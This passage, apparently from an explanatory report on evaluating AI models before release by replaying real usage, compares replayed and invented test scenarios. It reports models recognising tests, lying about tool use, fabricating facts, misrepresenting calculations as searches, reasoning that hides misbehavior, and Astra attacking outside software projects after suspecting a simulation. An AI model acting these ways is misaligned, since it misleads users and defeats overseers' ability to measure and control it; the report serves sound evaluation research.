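| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

By all three measures, the replays resembled real use far more than the scheming tests did. But these were replays of chats, and replaying an agent's work is harder because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' replies. When that model had little information, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when they gave that model the original run, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of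 past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the runs apart.

Newer models may be harder to convince that a simulation is real. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, picked the simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this figure more informative than the awareness rates, but Astra may notice things that Sol misses.

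Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior in these replays, and Sol received 73. The reduction was similar without the tasks where either model expressed awareness, so expressed awareness doesn't explain the difference. However, OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the models' reasoning, and in its other tests, Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did, so some of the reduction could come from reasoning that is harder to judge.

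### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of unwanted behavior. They registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new ones in April before looking at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome but not made before release. These are six of them, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

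| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. The other five were all too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The worst was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted that the rate would fall, when it tripled.

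On the registered measure, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, though they were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors. They did better where rates changed by at least half, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases, and they caught the tripling in lies about tools. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

OpenAI's usual tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Replay gave better forecasts than these tests for six of the nine behaviors that both methods covered. The researchers corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat it as confirmation. They also report that replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases with large changes, compared with 7 of 13 for the usual tests. Only four of those 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the rest come from looking back at two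 earlier releases.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The rates still differed from those in real use, so the simulation itself was causing errors. Without this problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the replays generated text through different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

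### Choosing between replayed and invented scenarios

Replays can only cover what people have already asked. If OpenAI gives a model a new tool, such as one that makes payments, old conversations contain no requests to use it. A more capable model may also attract new users who make other kinds of requests. The GPT-5.4 study left out conversations with file attachments and business customers' traffic. It also generated only one reply per conversation, so it couldn't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over many messages.

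Replaying old conversations can also miss rare behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results would help only with failures that old conversations can trigger.

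Outsiders also lack access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outside auditors could use WildChat for rough estimates of chat behavior, but the researchers haven't tested a public substitute for data on agents' work.

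Invented scenarios can include the payment tool before anyone has used it, and can put a one-in-ten-million situation in every run. Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Replaying ordinary office work probably wouldn't have produced this situation.

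Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A tendency to misbehave in apparent simulations can therefore cause harm in deployment too.

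Testers can combine the two approaches by starting from a real session and changing one thing, such as adding the payment tool or making a folder read-only, as in the altered agent environments described earlier. The surroundings stay realistic, but the change itself may look planted. Testers should measure awareness again after the change and report the results separately for each kind of change.
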